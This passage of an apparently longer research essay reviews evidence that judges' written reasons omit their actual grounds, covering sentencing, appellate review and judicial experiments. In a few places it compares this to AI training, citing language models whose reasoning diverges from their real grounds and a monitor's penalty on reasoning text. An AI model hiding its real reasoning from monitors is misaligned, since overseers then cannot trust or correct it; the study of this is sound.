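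Judges commonly used findings drafted by the winning side. Hall's *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman*, a paper for litigators, reported that most appeals courts thought judges should not abandon fact-finding to the lawyers. It quoted a 1942 opinion in which Judge Jerome Frank wrote that ascertaining facts "is not a mechanical act". The Ninth Circuit was more forgiving in a 1986 decision that appears in Alexi's *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant*. It said that trial judges with too many cases often have to rely on the winner's draft. The judge in that case had checked and corrected the draft carefully, though almost three years after he heard the evidence.

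An appeals panel can compare the opinion with the lawyers' draft to see how much the judge copied, but the comparison doesn't show how much she thought about the case first. She also doesn't have to find the words herself, so she may not discover that the decision "won't write", meaning that she can't justify it in writing. Appeals courts sometimes object to such copying. Oldfather cites a 2004 case in which the Third Circuit sharply criticized a trial judge for issuing an opinion that one of the parties had prepared.

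### "The same sentence anyway"

A judge can also give two independent grounds for a ruling, so that the losing party has to defeat both on appeal. The panel may uphold the ruling on the stronger ground without learning which one persuaded the judge, or whether either did.

Federal judges sometimes add a standard statement at sentencing that they would have imposed the same sentence even if they had calculated the guidelines range incorrectly. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, but a judge must still calculate the recommended range before deciding whether to go outside it in light of factors listed in a statute. A wrong calculation is a serious procedural error and can lead to a new sentencing unless the appeals panel finds that it was harmless, which the judge's statement can help to show. In a Fifth Circuit case on FindLaw, the statement began, "Even if I'm wrong as to my ruling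 on these objections". The judge also paraphrased it in the written statement of reasons.

The formula can lead an appeals court to uphold a sentence even when the government concedes an error in the guideline range. A judge sentenced Haskin to 48 months after raising his guideline range because of a supposed connection between his ammunition and some marijuana. On appeal, the government conceded that the evidence did not support the increase. The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentence because the judge had said it would be 48 months with or without the increase. In a drug case, also on FindLaw, the Fourth Circuit upheld a sentence without deciding whether the trial judge had calculated the drug quantity correctly. The practice began before the guidelines became advisory. In 2001, the Tenth Circuit declined to rule on a disputed increase because the trial judge had made a similar statement, and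 it cited cases in which the sentence fell within both possible ranges.

Appeals courts have even asked for such statements. In 2004, when it was unclear whether the guidelines were constitutional, the Fourth Circuit recommended that trial judges announce an alternative sentence in case the guidelines were struck down. In *United States v. Shatley* (2006), it relied on such a sentence to excuse an error. There is a practical case for this, since a new hearing wastes time if the judge would impose the same sentence again.

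In the statement, the judge claims that the disputed finding made no difference to the sentence, which is a claim about her actual grounds. The vary-and-compare test could check this, but the panel has only her word, and she knew when she gave it that it might protect her from reversal.

She may also be sincere but wrong. Nancy Gertner, a former federal trial judge in Massachusetts, argues in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* (2021) that having to calculate the range first anchors a judge to that number. If Gertner is right, the judge might have chosen a lower sentence had she started from the lower range.

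Some panels require more than the formula. In a later case, the Tenth Circuit said that "boilerplate" remarks to avoid reversal are not enough, and that the judge must explain why she would impose the same sentence under a different range. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Rafael Vasquez*, the panel accepted a statement from a judge who had heard both sides and explained why 135 months was right under any calculation, and contrasted it with a statement that gives no justification. The government relied on a similar distinction when it defended a sentence before the Supreme Court, stressing in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Winn, 2024) that the trial judge had considered the alternative range. Judges on the same court have also disagreed about the issue. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Unis Bah*, one judge wrote separately to argue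 that an identical alternative sentence made the error harmless.

Requiring an explanation gives the panel something to check, such as whether the judge's reasons make sense for the lower range. But judges read these decisions and know what to add. A judge who considered the lower range may write nearly the same paragraph as one who only wants to protect her sentence from reversal. The case law is therefore evidence that the formula works on appeal, but it can't be used to estimate how often the formula is untrue.

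### Reciting the factors

Gertner, a former trial judge, describes how the rules shifted the grounds judges gave for lower sentences. Miscalculating the guideline range was a sure way to be reversed, so most trial judges took no chances with it. A judge who thought a guideline too harsh could have argued for a new reading of it, but it was safer to accept the narrowest reading, usually the government's, and then go below the range under the statutory factors, where review was more lenient.

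The factors include the need to protect the public, to promote respect for the law and to avoid unwarranted disparities between sentences. Gertner writes that too many of the judges who departed from the guidelines did little more than list the factors and add a perfunctory explanation, which most appeals courts accept. The First Circuit has even allowed a panel to infer a judge's reasons by comparing the parties' arguments with what the judge did, which means the panel supplies the reasons it is supposed to review.

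A list of factors may be an honest record. But the statute requires judges to consider these factors and supplies the wording, so the panel cannot tell from the list alone whether a judge weighed each one carefully or weighed none.

Judges who reveal more of their thinking can increase the risk of reversal. *Where Procedure Meets Substance* (Coffin, 2010), a paper by a lawyer for the federal public defenders, describes two judges whose candour contributed to a reversal. One said he treated the sentencing guidelines as presumptively reasonable, which trial judges may not do, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision that had upheld his sentence. The other imposed life imprisonment in a crack cocaine case, but remarked that Congress would probably reduce the harsh treatment of crack and that the defendant would deserve relief if it did. The Seventh Circuit vacated the sentence because these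 comments suggested that the judge might not have asked whether life was more than necessary. If either judge had only recited the sentencing factors, the reviewing court would have had less to object to.

Coffin nevertheless wants panels to demand more explanation, and has some evidence that doing so changes decisions. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court said that a judge must write enough to satisfy the panel that she considered the parties' arguments and had a reasoned basis for her decision. It then upheld a sentence that the judge had barely explained. Appeals courts have since applied the requirement more strictly in some cases. Coffin collected cases in which they sent a sentence back because of a procedural error, such as an inadequate explanation, and found that the new sentence differed from the old one in more than half of the cases.

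The sentences changed, so the judges did more than write better reasons for the same decisions. But Coffin's collection is not a random sample, and she compiled it to encourage defence lawyers to appeal. A second hearing also gives the lawyers another chance to argue, so some changes may be due to their arguments rather than the judge's need to explain.

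## What court records show about review and judges' choices

Other researchers have compared judges' decisions under stricter and looser review, using court records in bulk rather than selected cases as Coffin did. These records rarely include the judge's opinion. But federal sentencing files list the official steps by which the judge reached the sentence, so a researcher can find the step at which judges differ.

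### The party gap in federal sentences

Schanzenbach and Tiller tested the theory of instrument choice on federal sentences from 1992 to 2001. They excluded immigration cases, life sentences and incomplete files, which left 365,062 cases. Judges adjusted the offence level in 91 per cent of these cases, more often down than up. They departed from the guideline range on their own initiative in about 11 per cent, nearly always to shorten the sentence.

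The Sentencing Commission collects the files but does not release the judges' names, so Schanzenbach and Tiller used the share of judges in each district appointed by Democratic presidents. That share changed as judges retired and were replaced, and the researchers tested whether sentences in the same district changed with it. They adjusted for the type of crime and for the defendant's record, age, race, sex and education. They reported the result as the difference in sentences between a district with only Democratic appointees and one with only Republican appointees.

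The size of the gap depends on which offence level the researcher holds constant. Suppose two couriers carry the same drugs and both start at level 30. One judge finds that her courier was a minor participant, which lowers him to level 28 and takes about 20 months off the minimum sentence, but the other judge makes no such finding. A researcher who compares the couriers by their starting level sees a gap of about 20 months. If he compares each courier only with other defendants at the same final level, he sees no gap, because each judge imposed a normal sentence for the level she found.

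The table gives Schanzenbach and Tiller's estimates. A minus sign means shorter sentences under Democratic appointees.

| Type of crime | Final level held constant | Starting level held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | −6.4 months | −8.9 months |
| Theft | −3.6 months | −7.6 months |
| Drugs | +1.7 months | −7.1 months |
| White-collar | +1.7 months | +6.9 months |

None of the gaps was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level when the final offence level was held constant. When the starting level was held constant instead, the gaps for violent and drug crimes were significant, while the gap for theft was similar in size but too uncertain to be significant by itself. The average sentence for these three kinds of crime was about 70 months, so the gap was roughly a tenth of the average sentence. Much of it arises when judges find facts. Schanzenbach and Tiller conclude that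 judges mask their discretion in calculating the offence level.

The evidence for this is clearest in drug cases, where the gap disappears once the final level is fixed. For violent crimes, about 6 of the 9 months remain, so findings of fact may explain only a small part of that gap. However, when Schanzenbach and Tiller allowed each type of crime its own trend over time, the drug gap fell to 5.4 months and was no longer significant by itself. But the method may also understate the judge's influence in drug cases, because drug quantity determines the starting level and the judge settles disputes about quantity at sentencing. Without any control for the starting level, the drug gap was 15 months.

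Schanzenbach and Tiller then classified each appeals court by the party that had appointed most of its judges. In cases without a departure, where judges could change the range only through their findings, sentences for violent, theft and drug crimes were nearly 8 months shorter under Democratic appointees. This gap did not vary significantly with the politics of the appeals court. But departures, excluding those prosecutors had requested to reward cooperation, cut sentences by about 6.5 months more when a Democratic bench sat under a mostly Democratic appeals court than in any other combination. Departures there were larger, though not detectably more frequent.

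The party gap in total sentences was estimated at about 5.5 months under a mostly Republican appeals court and nearly 12 under a mostly Democratic one, although the difference between those figures was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. If trial judges under an unfriendly appeals court could have replaced every departure with a convenient finding, total sentences would have been the same under either kind of court. Review seems to have pushed judges towards findings of fact and also to have limited how far they could move the sentence.

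The same two researchers later studied a smaller set of cases in which they knew the party of the president who had appointed each judge. Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller (2009) report in *Policing Politics at Sentencing* that the gap was much the same, at 7 to 8 months for serious crimes such as robbery and drug trafficking. This answers the main objection to the first study, that a district's make-up is a crude stand-in for the judge.

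Republican appointees did not depart upwards from the sentencing guidelines more often under Republican appeals courts. Bibas and colleagues explain that the guidelines already recommended long sentences and offered many upward adjustments, so a judge who wanted a severe sentence seldom needed to depart from them. They recommend that appeals courts review more closely any findings that change a sentence substantially, and the combined effect of several findings in one case. Appeals courts would then defer less to trial judges where judges of different parties differ most predictably.

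### When the standard of review changes

A more direct test is to keep the sentencing system the same and change how closely appeals courts review departures. Until 1996, some appeals courts decided afresh whether a departure was permissible. The Supreme Court then told them to defer more to sentencing judges. Congress restored fresh review in 2003, and the Court replaced it with a looser test in 2005.

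Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011), in *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, used such changes in the standard of review to test whether review constrains judges. Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees, and the difference grew significantly when review was deferential. If judges could protect the sentences they wanted simply by writing better reasons, stricter review would not have affected this difference. This is the best evidence from court records that strict review changes decisions as well as their wording.

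This evidence is not conclusive, because changes in the standard of review tend to coincide with other changes. The 2003 law also made downward departures harder to justify, and the 2005 decision made the guidelines advisory. Schanzenbach and Tiller also cite research by Hofer and colleagues, who found little change in the rate of downward departures after 1996. Both results can be right, since an average can stay level while the gap between lenient and severe judges widens.

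Judges appointed before the guidelines existed departed from them more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees, and the standard of review did not significantly affect their decisions. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges more if they respect the rules they apply. Age may also have played a part, since judges near the end of a career have less to lose from a reversal. Either way, the same scrutiny can correct some judges' decisions without affecting others'.

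### Choosing a ground in environmental cases

Judges also choose between grounds when they review government agencies. An appeals court that wants to strike down an Environmental Protection Agency rule can hold that the statute forbids the rule, or that the agency reasoned badly in adopting it. The first is a ruling on the law, which the Supreme Court can easily check and may want to correct. The second depends on the details of one long administrative record.

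The theory of instrument choice predicts that judges who expect a hostile Supreme Court will prefer to fault the agency's reasoning. Smith and Tiller (2002) tested this in *The Strategy of Judging*, using appeals court decisions about the agency. According to Schanzenbach and Tiller, they found support for it. However, Smith and Tiller assumed the political relationship between the higher and lower courts instead of measuring it, which weakens the result.

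Deciding on the safer ground has a drawback for judges, because an agency that loses over its reasoning can write a better explanation and adopt the same rule again. It could not do that if the court had held that the statute forbids the rule.

### Is fear of reversal the cause?

These findings fit the view that judges dislike reversal and act to avoid it, but they don't establish the motive. A judge may follow a higher court because she thinks that is her job, or because its past decisions help her find the right answer. The motive matters because a judge who wants to get the law right gains nothing by hiding her actual grounds.

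Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, tested whether federal appeals courts follow the Supreme Court because they fear being reversed. They took 450 cases from 1961 to 1990, fifteen from each year, in which a defendant had challenged a police search. A statistical model predicted how the Supreme Court would have ruled from the facts of each search, such as where it took place and whether the police had a warrant. The appeals courts' rulings matched this prediction in 354 cases, or 79 per cent.

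The Supreme Court can reverse a decision only if it agrees to hear the case, so Klein and Hume estimated how likely the Court was to hear each case. The chance was higher if the trial judge had published an opinion, if all the judges of the appeals court had sat together, if appeals courts disagreed on the issue, or if fewer cases were competing for review that year. If fear of reversal made judges comply, they should have complied most when review was most likely.

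The appeals courts complied with the Supreme Court's likely view less often when the risk of review was higher. They ruled as the Supreme Court probably would have in 50 of the 52 cases with the lowest risk, and in five of the nine with the highest. After adjustment for the judges' politics and for how predictable the Supreme Court's view was, compliance fell by about 6 percentage points as the chance of review rose from 10 to 50 per cent.

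The Supreme Court tends to take difficult cases, in which a judge may honestly reach a different answer, so disagreement in those cases doesn't show that judges defy the Court when they expect review. Adjusting for predictability is unlikely to remove all of that difficulty, which could hide a modest effect of fear of reversal. Klein and Hume are also careful about what they tested, comparing it to the question of why most people don't sell drugs. More police on the street may reduce dealing, but that would not prove that fear of the police is why most people don't deal.

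The other evidence they review is mixed. Appeals judges in one survey ranked the Supreme Court's likely reaction low among the influences on their decisions, and trial judges in another study gave similar answers about appeals courts. As with the bail judges, these answers may not match what the judges do. Cross and Tiller found that appeals judges were more likely to follow a rule that went against their politics when a colleague from the other party sat on the panel. The colleague's presence restrained conservative judges more than liberal ones. This counts against the otherwise plausible explanation that judges feared the colleague would alert the Supreme Court, because the Court was conservative at the time and liberal judges had more to fear from it.

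Van Winkle found contrary evidence when studying a more immediate threat, in which all the judges of an appeals court can rehear a case and overturn the three-judge panel. Judges in the political minority on their court dissented less often when outnumbered on a panel, which is consistent with wanting to avoid the full court's attention.

Higher courts are much more likely to review the decisions of trial judges than those of the appeals judges Klein and Hume studied. Fear of reversal may therefore explain little of what appeals judges do but still explain part of why trial judges sentence differently under strict review.

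### How neutral the reviewers are

Schanzenbach and Tiller assumed that an appeals court is easier on trial judges who share its politics. Earlier studies of reversals mostly found no such favouritism, but they covered only a few thousand cases or a single court. Cohen and Dehejia (2025), in *Judges Judging Judges*, examined more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020 and did find favouritism, most clearly after 2000 and in published decisions.

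Panels reversed in 37 per cent of published cases after 2000, far above the rate for all appeals, because courts tend to publish the contested ones. All-Republican panels were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge nominated by a Democratic president than one nominated by a Republican. All-Democratic panels were more likely to reverse Republican nominees, by the same margin.

The panel's politics made a larger difference. A Republican-nominated trial judge was about 13 percentage points more likely to be reversed by a panel of three Democratic nominees than by a panel of three Republican nominees. For a Democratic-nominated trial judge, the same change of panel raised the risk of reversal by about half as much.

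Trial judges from the two parties may rule differently, so a panel could be reacting to the ruling rather than to the judge. To test this, Cohen and Dehejia separated politically charged cases from the rest. If panels were objecting only to the other side's legal philosophy, the effect should have been stronger in the charged cases. It was similar in both groups, which suggests that party affinity itself plays some part. Judges appointed before 2000 also showed the pattern in later cases, so newer, more partisan appointments cannot fully explain it.

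Party match is thus probably one of the actual grounds of reversal, though presumably no panel gives it as a reason. If so, the appellate judges who review trial judges' reasoning also have a gap between their stated and actual grounds. The effect is limited, since 3.5 points is about a tenth of the 37 percent base reversal rate. But a trial judge who can guess the politics of her appeals court has some reason to adjust to the judges she expects to review her, as well as to the law.

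Overworked panels might also uphold decisions out of habit. Howell's *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (2026) tested whether extra judges would change this, using more than 700,000 published opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Reversal rates did not change significantly after legislatures added judges, but the estimates are imprecise, so the study could have missed a real effect.

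### Most orders come without full reasons

Most of a trial judge's decisions leave a higher court much less to examine than the decisions discussed so far. Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker (2007), in *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine*, followed a thousand cases in four federal trial courts and recorded every order the judges made. Only 3 per cent of the orders came with a full written explanation. Many orders, such as those setting a new hearing date, are routine and need none. But even among orders that applied the law to the facts, judges fully explained only 17 per cent.

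Hoffman and colleagues also examined when judges write opinions. They found no sign that judges wrote more to please the public, to advance their careers or because the subject was interesting. Judges were three times as likely to write an opinion when ruling on summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, as when ruling on a dispute over the exchange of evidence. They also wrote more in cases that the loser later appealed, and less in cases that prisoners had brought.

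Hoffman and colleagues suggest that fear of reversal explains this pattern. A summary judgment can end the case, and an appeals court examines it afresh, whereas it rarely disturbs a ruling about the exchange of evidence. The data fit this explanation but do not distinguish it from a simpler one, that important and difficult questions deserve stated reasons and are also more likely to be appealed.

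If the suggestion is right, the prospect of review makes judges write more, though it may also lead some to write less, the fourth response to scrutiny. A judge who expects an appeal on a point of law may need a full opinion to defend her ruling, while one whose decision is safe by default can say almost nothing. Either way, a researcher who studies only written opinions sees a small and unusual part of what judges decide.

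### A random check on veterans' judges

The judges, courts or periods compared above may differ in other ways. A programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals came closer to an experiment. The board has about 90 judges, who decide disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly disability payments. A veteran who loses can appeal to a specialised federal court.

For nearly fifteen years, the board picked 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions at random and had a team of lawyers read them. If the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo so she could correct the draft before the veteran received it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare the drafts the team had read with those it had not. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how many veterans appealed or on how often the court sent cases back.

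Ho and colleagues blame the programme's second purpose, measuring the board's accuracy. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy figure, which mattered for the board's funding, so the team was very reluctant to record errors. The board told Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions whose drafts the team had passed as free of error, the court sent the case back almost three-quarters of the time, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works.

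Those two figures conflict less than they appear to, because veterans with strong complaints are more likely to appeal. The random comparison does not have this problem. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues concluded from it, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, that the board used the programme to give Congress "the appearance of accuracy". David Ames used to run the office that did the checking.

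The design limits what we can learn from the experiment about judges. Reported accuracy was above 90 per cent, so the team flagged fewer than one draft in ten. Even if the judges had acted on every memo, most of the drafts the team read would not have changed, so the average effect could only have been small. The board also drew its sample from drafts already written, so every judge faced the same chance of a check while writing. Comparing checked with unchecked drafts therefore cannot show whether that chance made all the judges more careful.

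The programme had changed little in this respect by the time of GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report to Congress by the government's audit office. The lawyers recorded an error only if they considered it "undebatable" and a majority of the team agreed. The judge could ignore the memo, and the board did not track whether she did. In the 2022 financial year, the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the board's newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent.

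From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80 per cent of the cases veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons were that the board had not adequately explained its findings. Board officials complained that no statute defines an adequate explanation, and that the two sides' lawyers often agree to a remand before any judge looks at the case. GAO answered that such agreements generally involve an admitted error or a need for more information.

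The court therefore spends most of its effort on the stated reasons. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) argues that there is little evidence that these remands do much good. If the court finds that the board failed to collect a medical record, the board has to get it, and the record may change the result. But the board can comply with a remand for an inadequate explanation by writing a longer refusal.

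### What the records leave out

Researchers can use statistics to identify an actual ground for judges' decisions without reading their opinions. Studies show that the party of the president who appointed a judge helps predict how serious an offence she will find. But party may reflect views about punishment, drug laws or how far to trust the police, and researchers cannot separate these using sentencing files.

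Researchers also can't test a factor that the files omit. The Sentencing Commission records a defendant's age, race and sex, but not whether he had a beard. If some judges of each party disliked beards and others didn't, the effect would appear only as unexplained variation between sentences.

Sentencing data also don't distinguish an honest finding from a convenient one. Suppose Democratic appointees find that a courier played a minor role more often than Republican appointees do in similar cases. Some judges must be letting their general outlook affect what they find. But the figures don't show whether the Democrats find too many minor roles or the Republicans too few, and every judge may believe her own finding. The data include the offence level but not the judge's written justification for it. To detect disguised reasons, a researcher would need to see how both the sentence and the justification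 change as review becomes stricter.

Judges also have much of their influence before they write anything. More than 90 per cent of federal sentences in the period Schanzenbach and Tiller studied followed a guilty plea, and lawyers negotiate pleas with the likely judge in mind. They found no link between the politics of a district's judges and the starting offence level. This is some reassurance that judges' politics did not affect the bargaining, though they could not observe it directly.

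Successful correction is even harder to find in the records. If a judge meant to add two years for the beard but dropped them after thinking about the appeals court, she imposes an ordinary two-year sentence. The defendant has no reason to appeal it, and the case file looks the same as if she had never noticed the beard.

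## Experiments with judges: what their reasons omit, and whether having to give reasons changes the decision

Researchers who run experiments with judges can collect written reasons for each decision, which sentencing files usually lack. They can also test whether having to give reasons corrects judges' decisions, by asking some judges to explain their decisions and others only to decide.

### Two generals

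Spamann and Klöhn asked 32 American federal judges to imagine sitting on the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Each judge received a tablet with the briefs, the agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision, and had 50 minutes to decide the appeal and explain the result in a paragraph.

The trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes. He had supplied an allied army in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was killing civilians. Both sides agreed that he had not aimed his help specifically at the crimes. The only question was whether the law allowed him to be convicted anyway.

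The experimenters randomly varied how the file described the general and which side an earlier decision by the same tribunal favoured. In some files, the general was a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. In the others, he was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped to run a reconciliation commission. These details about him don't affect what aiding and abetting means. The earlier decision was a weak precedent either way, because the one for the defence had defined aiding and abetting only in passing, and the one for the prosecution concerned an officer in the same army as the men who committed the crimes.

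The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) lists every judge's decision and explanation. The judges upheld the Serb's conviction in 13 of 15 cases (87 per cent) and the Croat's in 7 of 17 (41 per cent). The precedent made no detectable difference. Judges upheld the conviction in 9 of 14 cases (64 per cent) when the precedent favoured the defence and in 11 of 18 (61 per cent) when it favoured the prosecution. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

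Anyone who read only the explanations would have agreed with the professors. Of the 29 judges who gave reasons, 20 discussed the precedent, and none gave the general's character as a ground. One judge mentioned the Croat's remorse, but only to discount it because it came after the event. That judge upheld his conviction.

The explanations also show how little a weak precedent restricts a judge. Dicta are remarks in an opinion that were not needed to decide the case, and later courts are free to ignore them. One judge who upheld the Serb's conviction dismissed the defence's precedent as dicta. Another, whose file contained the prosecution's precedent, also called that precedent dicta, but wrote that it "should be transformed into decisional law". In the Serb's case, all five judges who discussed the prosecution's precedent followed it, while five of the six who discussed the defence's precedent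 did not. Each judge saw only one file, so no single judge was inconsistent.

Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, because they recorded a reversal but wrote reasons for upholding the conviction. With their entries corrected, 14 of 15 judges upheld the Serb's conviction and 9 of 17 upheld the Croat's. The gap falls from 45 percentage points to 40, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in fifty experiments.

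The judges answered anonymously, in an invented case, with no court above them, so fear of reversal cannot explain why they left the general's character out of their reasons. They may not have noticed its influence, or they may have written what judges usually write. Either way, a reasoning gap can arise without a reviewer, as it did when Yan and Hewitt trained language models without penalizing the models' reasoning. A judge cannot disclose an influence she has not noticed, and the prospect of an appeal will help only if it leads her to notice it.

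### How well the result holds up

Thirty-two judges are a small sample, and later studies found smaller effects or none. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) also gave the case to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India, and pooled their answers with the American ones in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*. The 299 judges in the combined sample upheld the Serb's conviction only 9 percentage points more often than the Croat's, a difference that chance would produce about 6 times in 100.

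American and Chinese judges made up a quarter of the pooled sample, but a rough calculation from the separate results suggests they account for most of the 9 points. Judges in the other five countries may have paid little attention to the general's character. The first American estimate was also probably too high, as striking results from small samples often are.

Outside the United States, some judges received a much stronger precedent. The experimenters had based the case on that of a real general, Momčilo Perišić, whom the tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted in 2013. They gave these judges that decision with the names changed, so the judges had a ruling for the defence on the same facts. These judges upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than judges given the precedent for the prosecution, again a difference that could easily be chance. Among judges who mentioned the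 precedent in their reasons, the difference was 11 points, which could also be chance. Discussing a precedent is therefore at best a weak sign that a judge followed it.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021), the published version of the study, describes the precedents as horizontal, meaning that they came from other panels of the same court, so these results do not mean that judges ignore higher courts. A trial judge risks reversal for defying a higher court but usually not for disagreeing with an equal.

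The same judges also chose a prison sentence after reading instructions that used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. The number had no legal standing, but judges who saw a higher one tended to choose a longer sentence. The link was weak, though unlikely to be due to chance, and it gives some support to Gertner's claim that calculating a guideline range first anchors a judge to it.

A further experiment did not find the sympathy effect. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, varying the law and which party deserved sympathy. They preregistered the study, fixing the design and analysis in advance, which stops researchers from searching the data for a striking result. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. In an earlier draft (Klerman and Spamann, 2021), they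 also reported, to their surprise, that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it.

Judges may have less reason to dislike anyone in an ordinary car accident case than to dislike a general who gloats over the dead. But the failure still matters, because the 2022 study was larger than the first American one and its authors had less freedom in the analysis. The safest reading is that an irrelevant fact about a party sways judges in some cases but not others, and that nobody can yet predict how much.

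A weak effect of law also does not imply a strong effect of bias. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, point out that experiments leave much of the variation between judges unexplained, and either legal or non-legal factors could account for it. For example, two judges may disagree about the Croat because they read the statute differently, even if neither cares about his remorse.

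Researchers cannot make up for the shortage of judges by testing students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the generals' case to 91 students from elite American law schools and found the opposite of the result for judges: the precedent influenced the students, but the general's character did not. The small sample of judges may explain part of the difference, but Spamann and Klöhn strongly reject the idea that the two groups behave alike. Experiments with students or the public, including those on illegal searches and naked shoppers, are therefore better evidence of how people in general justify their decisions than of how often judges justify theirs in the same way.

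### Finding a respectable reason

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how serving Chinese judges justify decisions swayed by legally irrelevant facts. They first confirmed that such facts could influence these judges, then examined what the judges wrote. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the result, and adjusted whether a rule applied. They also found or denied that one event had caused another, or that a person could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

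The judge who dislikes the bearded defendant could use any of these techniques. She could interpret a rule on abuse of a position of trust broadly enough to cover his job. She could find that he should have foreseen that a victim would lose her house, or conclude from an ambiguous email that he had planned the fraud for months. Judges routinely make such rulings, often correctly.

If she expects an appeal, she has reason to rely on the email, because the panel would defer to her on it. Liu and Li did not test how judges behave under review, but the range of techniques they found helps explain why strict review of one kind of ruling can lead a judge to base the decision on another ground.

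Lawyers face a similar requirement when they choose a jury. In American trials, each side may dismiss some prospective jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race. If the other side objects, the lawyer may have to offer a race-neutral explanation. In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton (2007) had college students, law students and practising lawyers play the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. Participants were more likely to dismiss a prospective juror when the experimenters described him as Black, but they rarely mentioned race when explaining the choice and instead cited something else in his description.

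The participants did not have to invent reasons. Most people have done or said something that a lawyer could cite as a reason to doubt them, so requiring an acceptable explanation prevents few dismissals.

### A ban on citing precedent

Chinese judges are under a rule closer to a monitor's penalty on reasoning text, because it restricts what they may write. The Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for Guiding Cases that it selects and edits. By the end of 2017 it had issued only 92 of these, while its public database held more than 40 million legal documents.

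Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, trace the ban to China's centralised political system, in which officials associate law made by judges with independence from the Communist Party. The wording of the ban may leave room to discuss an earlier case without basing the judgment on it, but as far as the researchers know, Chinese courts never mention one. In surveys, most judges also deny that precedent matters much. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong province, 62 per cent said that earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions.

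To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the generals' case to 48 judges from Zhejiang province as part of the seven-country study. Each judge's file contained one of three precedents.

| Precedent in the file | Judges | Reversed the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, for the prosecution | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| Weak, for the defence | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Strong, for the defence | 10 | 6 (60%) |

If the precedents made no difference, chance would produce results this uneven in about two of every hundred experiments. Yet only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent. Ten judges had the strong precedent, and six of them reversed the conviction. Only two of the ten mentioned it, one to follow it and one to reject it, so at least four of the six who reversed left it out of their reasons. When Liu and colleagues excluded all 14 judges who mentioned a precedent, the differences between the groups barely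 changed.

The computer also recorded which documents the judges opened and for how long. They spent an average of nearly three minutes on the precedent and less than one on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first. The precedents were longer, but nobody had time to read either document in full, so the times reflect what the judges thought worth reading.

The ban applies to the text of the judgment, so a judge can obey it by ignoring earlier cases or by following one and presenting its reasoning as her own. In the terms that Kaufmann and colleagues use for AI training, the ban is in conflict with an accurate account of the decision whenever an earlier case influenced it. Their framework predicts that judgments will leave out that influence, and the Chinese results fit the prediction.

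Following precedent is legitimate, though. It helps courts treat similar cases alike, and judges in most other countries would cite the earlier case openly. The ban hides a ground that litigants would benefit from knowing. Chinese lawyers already search for earlier decisions and show them to judges, and Liu and colleagues worry that people with bad lawyers lose out when nobody says openly which decisions judges follow.

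The evidence that precedent influenced these judges is weaker than the percentages make it look, because it depends on ten people. Seven of the 48 judges gave reasons that seemed to ignore the law or the agreed facts. Without them, the reversal rates were 11, 20 and 50 per cent, and the difference between the three groups was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the seven may have ignored the law on purpose to reach the result they wanted. If so, excluding them removes part of what the study set out to measure.

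The results from other countries are a further reason for caution. Every Indian judge who received the strong precedent upheld the conviction, and the pooled effect was small. If the precedent had no effect anywhere, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of a result as striking as China's in at least one of the six countries where judges received it. Chinese judges may differ from the others, but the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies heavily on its result.

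Liu and colleagues contrast the Chinese judges with the Americans, who usually discussed a precedent that had not detectably influenced them. That comparison is uneven, since no American judge saw the strong precedent and the weak ones had no detectable effect in China either. The two groups can be compared fairly on how often they mentioned a precedent, which 20 of 32 judges did in the United States and 14 of 48 did in China. Each country's court customs probably explain more of this difference than the precedent's influence on the judges does.

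Every judge in the study worked under the ban, so the experiment cannot show what lifting it would do. But nobody enforced the ban during the experiment. The judges were anonymous and the case was foreign, so they could have cited the precedent safely. Most still left it out, so the habit of omitting it appears to persist even without the threat that presumably created it.

### Writing before deciding

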